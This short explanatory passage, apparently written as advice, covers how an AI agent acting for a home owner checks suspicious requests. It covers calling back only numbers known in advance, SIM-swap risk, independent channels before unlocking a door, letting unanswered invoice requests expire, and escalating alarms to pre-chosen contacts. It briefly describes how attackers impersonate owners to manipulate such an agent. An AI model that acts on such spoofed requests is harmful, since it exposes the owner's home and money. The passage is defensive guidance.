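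Calling back to check a suspicious message works only if the agent already had the number before the message arrived, for example from the lease or the back of a bank card. A number in the message, or in an earlier email from the same sender, may belong to the attacker. After a SIM swap, even calls to a known number reach the attacker, so for anything as serious as unlocking a door, the agent should confirm through a channel that doesn't rely on that phone number.

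The owner may also not answer. A request to pay an invoice should then expire without payment, but if a smoke alarm goes off, the agent should call the next person on a list. The owner has to choose those people in advance and give the agent their numbers.
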